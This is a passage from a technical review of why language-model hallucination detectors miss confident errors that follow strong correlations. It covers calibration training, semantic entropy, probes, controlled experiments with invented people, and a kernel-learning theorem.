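Results from 2026 are mixed. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that RLCR lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.115 to 0.051 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 0.534 to 0.224 on the much harder problems of the 2024 AIME, an American competition. The paper proposes training reasoning and confidence separately so that neither interferes with the other.

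*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a failed attempt to train Qwen3-14B-Instruct with a similar reward on trivia questions. Over 437 training steps, the model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. These runs were only lightly tuned, so the failure is weak evidence against the method. Training the same model on suitable examples, without reinforcement learning, reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.031.

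A likely reason for such failures is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already produces, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If a model writes a confidence of 0.9 or more after nearly every answer, training can rarely reward it for writing 0.4. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that even after RLCR, stated confidences cluster on a few values that right and wrong answers share. It attributes this to having the model write its confidence as text and proposes a confidence output that training can adjust directly.

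Other researchers train models to abstain instead of stating a numerical confidence. Most of these methods give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a model trained this way has only one threshold. Of the earlier methods, TruthRL sets $\lambda$ to 1, which fixes the threshold at 0.5, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each value of $\lambda$. Uses that call for different thresholds, such as a hospital and a quiz show, would therefore need different models. The paper instead trains a single model to follow different confidence targets, much as Kalai and colleagues had proposed for tests. It reports competitive calibration with little loss of general ability.

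## Can confidence expose a false answer that follows a strong correlation?

If you ask a language model ten times for the birthday of someone it has never read about, it will probably give several different dates, as DeepSeek-V3 did for Adam Kalai, and the disagreement is a sign that it was guessing. If you ask for the nationality of a stranger called Ivanov, all ten replies may be "Russian". That is also a guess, and it is wrong if this Ivanov is Bulgarian, but the replies agree just as they would for a fact the model has memorized.

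### What the detectors measure

The cheapest detectors use the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Perplexity summarizes them for an answer of $N$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i\right)$$

An answer whose tokens all had probability 1 has a perplexity of 1, and a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a perplexity of 1.41. Other detectors compute the entropy of the next-token probabilities, for each token or over a short window of text. All of these scores treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, which is the wording problem described earlier.

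Repeated sampling avoids part of this problem. Self-consistency is the share of a model's replies to the same prompt that give the most common answer. SelfCheckGPT, a related method, flags sentences in one reply that conflict with the others. Neither method requires token probabilities.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how widely the replies differ in meaning. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the procedure:

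1. Sample $K$ replies to the same question.
2. Use a separate language-inference model to check whether each reply implies another and the other implies it back. If both hold, put the two replies in the same group.
3. Divide the size of each group by $K$ to get its probability $p_k$.
4. Compute the entropy of the $M$ groups:

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \log p_k$$

Suppose five of ten replies are "Paris", three are "It's Paris" and two are "Lyon". The entropy of the three wordings is 1.03. The first two wordings mean the same thing, so there are two meanings, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the semantic entropy is 0.50. If all ten replies gave different birthdays, the semantic entropy would be 2.30, the maximum for ten replies. Some versions, such as the one in *OpenHalDet* (2026), weight each reply by the probability the model gave it instead of counting all replies equally.

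Probes use the model's internal activity instead. Researchers train these simple classifiers on labelled examples to predict whether an answer is a hallucination. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence from Slobodkin et al. that this activity can indicate that a question has no answer even when the model then makes one up.

Apart from the probes, these detectors rely on a model being less sure, or less consistent, when it is wrong. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes semantic entropy as based on the idea that a model's replies agree in meaning when it is confident and diverge when it is uncertain. But the members of an ensemble can all agree on the same shortcut, and ten replies from one model have even more in common than ten ensemble members do.

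*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) points out that semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT depend only on the model's own output probabilities. So if a model answers "Russian" 95% of the time when asked the nationality of a Russian it has read about, and 95% of the time for a Bulgarian it hasn't, both detectors will on average score the two answers alike, and a better entropy formula can't separate them.

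Farquhar et al. (2024), who developed semantic entropy further, claimed only that it detects a subset of hallucinations. They called these confabulations, meaning arbitrary errors that vary from one reply to the next, so their claim does not cover a wrong answer that stays the same in every reply.

### An invented population

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* reports the most direct test of whether correlations make these detectors fail, because the researchers set the strength of the correlation. They invented 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. With probability $\rho$, they gave a person the attribute value assigned to that person's surname, and otherwise they drew one at random from all possible values. If $\rho$ is 0.9 and there are 100 cities, 90.1% of people with a given surname come from the city assigned to it.

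They trained models similar to GPT-2 from scratch on profiles of 10,000 of these people, with each profile worded in 50 ways. They then fine-tuned the models on 30 questions and answers about each of 5,000 of them. To test the detectors, they changed the middle names of 2,000 people from the training profiles to create people who did not exist. A good detector would flag the answers about the altered names and accept the others.

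With no correlation, some detectors did this well. As $\rho$ rose, AUROC fell for every detector, and at 0.9 most did poorly. The detectors included perplexity, two kinds of entropy, a score computed from the model's attention patterns, and linear probes. The models' answers about nonexistent people also matched the surname increasingly often. The detectors failed in the same way when the researchers further trained SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing open model, on the invented profiles.

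The decline in the probes' performance is perhaps the most informative result, since a probe doesn't rely on the model having low confidence in its false answers. The decline may occur because a model that predicts the birth city from the surname processes known and unknown people in much the same way, which leaves the probe little difference to detect.

The cue can also be the wording of a question instead of part of a name. In another version, the researchers linked this wording to the person's profession. Perplexity's AUROC was close to 1 without the link and fell sharply as the link grew stronger.

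### Guesses that are usually right

In the detector test, "hallucination" means an answer about someone who was not in the training data, rather than a false answer. A person invented by changing someone's middle name has no true birth city. The experiment therefore measures how well detectors separate recall from guessing.

That affects how to interpret the fall in AUROC. Suppose there are 100 possible cities, and a model has memorized everyone in its training set and is perfectly calibrated on new people from the same population.

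| $\rho$ | Confidence about a memorized person | Confidence about a new person | Accuracy about new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.010 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.505 | 50.5% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.901 | 90.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Since AUROC depends only on ranking, even a difference between 0.901 and 1 would be enough for a perfect AUROC if every value were exact. But real confidence varies from question to question, and this variation can hide a gap of 0.1 much more easily than a gap of 0.99. When $\rho$ is 1, there is no gap and AUROC is 0.5, even though every guess about a new person is right. So a falling AUROC in this test is not evidence of overconfidence.

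But calibration isn't enough to find the false answers. At $\rho = 0.9$, about one in ten guesses about new people is false, and the model gives the false guesses the same confidence as the true ones. Its confidence then has an AUROC of 0.5 for separating the two, even though its expected calibration error is zero. Rewards for calibrated confidence, such as those Damani and colleagues used, would at best teach the model to state 0.9 each time.

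Whether the model should answer depends on how serious an error would be. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, a model with a threshold of 0.75 should give all ten answers. But the errors all concern people who break the pattern, just as the wolf classifier's errors all concern dogs on snow and wolves on other backgrounds.

### Teaching a model to refuse

The researchers also tried refusal fine-tuning on models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. They added questions about unfamiliar people to the fine-tuning data, with "I don't know" as the correct reply. The unfamiliar names followed the same distribution as the familiar ones, so a model couldn't learn to refuse just by noticing odd names. They measured how often each model correctly answered questions on 5,000 familiar people and how often it refused to answer questions on 5,000 unfamiliar ones.

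Stronger correlations substantially lowered both figures, including in larger models. The abstract of *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* calls these hallucinations "immune to model scaling", but the controlled evidence for that claim comes from small models spanning a tenfold range of sizes.

The fall in correct answers might suggest that the correlation made the models forget. More detailed results from a medium-sized model point to something else. It gave almost no wrong answers about known people at any correlation strength from 0 to 0.9. Nearly all of the lost accuracy came from replying "I don't know". So the model refused questions about people it had read about and answered questions about people it had not, as one would expect if it had trouble telling the two groups apart. (A refusal doesn't prove that the fact was still stored, of course.)

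Training a model to refuse questions about some attributes of unknown people did not make it refuse questions about their other attributes.

### Questions about the real world

Nobody can set $\rho$ for the text that commercial models learn from. For their second test, the researchers used SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions mentioned earlier, and four real models: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. None of them is a current flagship model. The researchers asked each question ten times and took the most common answer. As a stand-in for correlation strength, they measured how often the things named in the question and the answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles:

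$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

$A$ is the set of articles that mention the things in the question, and $B$ is the set that mention those in the answer. If $A$ has 1,000 articles, $B$ has 500 and they share 100, then $J$ is 100/1,400, or about 0.07.

The researchers sorted the questions into five groups by this overlap. Self-consistency rose with overlap, and so did the confidence that models stated on a scale from 1 to 5. They also ran the other detectors on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose internal values are available. AUROC declined steadily for every method as overlap increased, and in the group with the highest overlap most detectors were barely better than guessing.

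One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), but the correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" had an overlap of 0.0785 with the ACM and 0.0099 with the Academy. The researchers conclude that the model relied on the link between her profession and the ACM. But Adve's name also overlapped more with the ACM (0.0006 compared with 0.0002), so it may also have been a cue.

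This evidence is observational. Overlap measures association, and most associations are not spurious, since true answers also tend to share articles with their questions. The averages for confidence and self-consistency appear to combine right and wrong answers, so they may rise with overlap partly because models knew more of the answers where overlap was high.

The decline in AUROC is better evidence, because AUROC compares right and wrong answers within the same group. But the groups contain different questions, and those with high overlap may also have more tempting wrong answers for other reasons, such as two societies both electing computer scientists. Separating these explanations would require changing how often the names appear together in a model's training text while keeping the questions the same.

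### A theorem about confident guesses

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* also has a theorem about a much simpler learner. The inputs are points on a sphere, and each has a label of 1 or −1. In the correlated region, the label follows a pattern: it is 1 with probability 0.99 in one part and −1 with probability 0.99 in the other. In the noisy region, the label is a coin flip that the learner can only memorize, like a birthday. (In the theorem, $\rho$ is roughly the share of inputs in the correlated region. The strength of the pattern stays at 99%.)

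The learner outputs a number $f(x)$ whose sign is the predicted label and whose absolute value is its confidence. The best output for a new point is the average label, which is $0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98$ in the positive part of the correlated region, −0.98 in the negative part and 0 in the noisy region. A detector flags the answer as a hallucination if $|f(x)|$ is below a threshold $\tau$.

The theorem concerns kernel interpolation, which predicts a label from a point's similarity to the $N$ training points:

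$$f_N(x) = k(x, X_N)\, k(X_N, X_N)^{-1}\, Y_N$$

Here $k(x, X_N)$ contains the similarities between $x$ and the training points, $k(X_N, X_N)$ those among the training points, and $Y_N$ the training labels. At a training point, the formula returns that point's label exactly, so confidence there is always 1, even if the label is noise. The theorem assumes conditions under which such a learner still predicts well on new points. This is called benign interpolation, an idea that followed from the debate over random labels.

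Under those conditions, earlier results imply that the average squared distance between $f_N$ and the best output shrinks in proportion to $N^{-2\alpha}$ for some positive $\alpha$. The average absolute distance can't exceed the square root of that, so it shrinks at least as fast as $N^{-\alpha}$. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds $1/\delta$ times its average with probability at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, then, a randomly drawn new point satisfies

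$$|f_N(x) - f^*(x)| \le \frac{C}{\delta}\, N^{-\alpha}$$

where $f^*$ is the best output and $C$ is a constant. With $C = 1$, $\alpha = 0.25$, $\delta = 0.1$ and a million training points, the right side is 0.32, which leaves a confidence of at least 0.66 at a new point in the correlated region. With more data, confidence approaches the values in this table.

| Region | Confidence at a training point | Confidence at a new point |
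|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 1 | about 0.98 |
| Noisy | 1 | about 0 |

A threshold of 0.5 catches guesses in the noisy region but accepts nearly all guesses in the correlated region. Other versions of the learner do no better. With a fixed amount of regularization, the learner doesn't fit the noise, so it no longer fits even the training points in the noisy region. If the kernel is so narrow that each training point affects only itself, the detector catches every guess, but only because the learner doesn't generalize at all and its output at a new point is almost always 0.

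The theorem is weaker than it may sound. An output of 0.98 corresponds to a probability of 0.99 for the predicted label, and that label is right 99% of the time. The learner is therefore calibrated in the correlated region, and 99 in 100 of the guesses called "undetected hallucinations" are true. The theorem also covers only thresholds below 0.98. With enough data, a threshold of 0.99 would separate training points from new ones, though a gap of 0.02 would be of little use in practice. The paper also states the result for every point in the region, but the proof bounds an average over points.

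The researchers extend the result to neural networks, including the transformers behind language models, because a very wide network behaves approximately like a kernel method. The theorem does not cover finite width, cross-entropy training or learned features, all of which real language models have. In a small experiment with a multilayer perceptron, a confidence-based detector did get worse as the correlated region grew.

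These guesses become overconfident only if the pattern is weaker where people use the model than in the training data. If the pattern held for only half of the people users asked about, the model's confidence would still be 0.99 but its accuracy would be 50%, much as the background classifier's confidence stayed at 0.95 when the backgrounds changed.

### When a wrong association wins

A model can follow a correlation even when the prompt contains information against it. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, treat this as a competition between associations. In their example, a text describes a successful singer who was born in New York and then begins his name with "El". Elvis Crespo fits, but the model may continue with Elton John, who was not born there. When they added a sentence saying that the singer had never watched *The Lion King*, the language model Olmo-7B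 became more likely to name Elton John, who composed songs for the film.

They define the association between a piece of input $s$, whose words don't have to be next to each other, and a piece of output $o$ as

$$\Psi(o, s) = \log \frac{P(o \mid s)}{P(o)}$$

If "Elton John" appears in 1% of all outputs and in 20% of those whose input mentions *The Lion King*, the association is $\log 20$, or 3.0. When the right and wrong answers are equally common overall and one trigger dominates for each, the wrong answer scores higher if its trigger has the stronger association.

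The size of the difference also determines whether repeated sampling can reveal the error. With a difference of 3, the model favours the wrong answer over the correct one by about 20 to 1. If these are the only two possible answers, ten replies will all repeat the error about 60% of the time. With a difference of 0, this happens about once in a thousand times. Sun and colleagues place spurious correlations and shortcuts in the group with a large difference, and rare facts in the group with little or no difference.

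The full version of their formula adds up the associations of every piece of the input and assumes that the pieces occur independently, which words in real text don't. If "Lion" and "King" each made "Elton John" 20 times as likely, the formula would raise a probability of 1% to 400%. It is better for illustrating the competition than for calculating probabilities.

Sun and colleagues look for the trigger of a known hallucination without measuring confidence. They put randomly chosen parts of the prompt into many new sentences and count how often the same wrong answer returns. They report that this identified more of the actual triggers than standard methods did, and that the triggers matched associations in the model's training text. The method explains hallucinations that somebody has already noticed, but does not detect new ones.

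### How common are confident errors?

*HACK* (2025) examined hallucinations on questions where the model had the knowledge to answer correctly. The model gave between 9% and 43% of these false answers with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Most were less certain, which fits Xiao and Wang's finding that hallucinations become more common as uncertainty rises. A detector that relies on uncertainty can therefore catch many errors and still miss the highly certain ones.

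*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers to which the model gave an average probability of at least 0.95. Self-consistency barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. More than 68% of one class of errors by instruction-tuned models persisted across ten new samples. Some of this failure comes from selecting only high-probability answers, which a model will mostly repeat whether they are right or wrong.

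The entropy of the final token probabilities did better, with AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732, so the output probabilities still contain some information about errors after the replies have stopped varying. But an AUROC of 0.7 leaves many errors undetected. Entropy can differ even when the top token has the same probability. If the top token has a probability of 0.95, entropy is 0.20 when one other token has the remaining 0.05, and 0.43 when 100 tokens share it equally.

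*Anchored Confabulation* (2026) tested whether partial evidence makes GPT-4o more consistent when it is wrong. On 160 questions with three samples each, consistency rose only among wrong answers, but the result was not statistically significant.

None of these three works varied a correlation in the training data, so they don't replicate the experiment with invented people. *The Alignment Paradox* attributes its stable errors to the training that follows pretraining, which is a different explanation.

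### Checking the answer against something else

A detector that uses outside evidence doesn't depend on the model's confidence. *Heaviside Continuity of Rolling Coefficients for Eliminating Epistemic Entropy* (2026) lists FActScore among such methods. FActScore splits a long answer into single facts and checks each against a collection of texts. HALoGEN, another benchmark, compares facts with trusted sources. An article about Sarita Adve's election would expose the error even if all ten replies had named the ACM.

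A person or a model still has to judge whether the article supports the answer. For a language model, this task is natural language inference, where learned associations can also mislead it. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) asked LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B whether one sentence implied another. They replaced the verb phrase of the first sentence with a random one, so that the right answer was almost always no. For instance, "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't imply that he is a politician from Texas.

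They also asked each model separately whether the second sentence was true. The models were 1.9 (LLaMA), 2.2 (GPT-3.5) and 2.0 (PaLM) times as likely to claim wrongly that the first sentence implied the second when they had judged the second to be true. In a check, 9.6% of the random first sentences did imply the second by accident, so a few of these "errors" were correct. LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, which suggests that the bias begins in pretraining.

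The models also relied on word frequency. A specific term such as "sprint" implies a general one such as "run", and is usually rarer. A rare phrase followed by a common one is therefore a useful sign of implication, but it doesn't show what the sentences mean. The three models were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to wrongly predict an implication when the first sentence had the rarer phrase.

McKenna and colleagues then scored the models across a range of confidence thresholds. Some models were close to random when the right answer contradicted what they had memorized as true. These models are old, but a model used for fact-checking could fail in the same way. If it already associates Adve with the ACM, it may report that an article supports the answer when it doesn't.

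Using a second model to measure uncertainty has a related weakness. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when one model computes the entropy of another's answer, the result reflects the second model's uncertainty. If both models were trained on similar text, both may assign a high probability to an Ivanov being Russian, even when he isn't.

A search may find no article about the stranger called Ivanov. That wouldn't reveal his nationality, but unlike ten identical replies from the model, it would be a reason to treat "Russian" as a guess.
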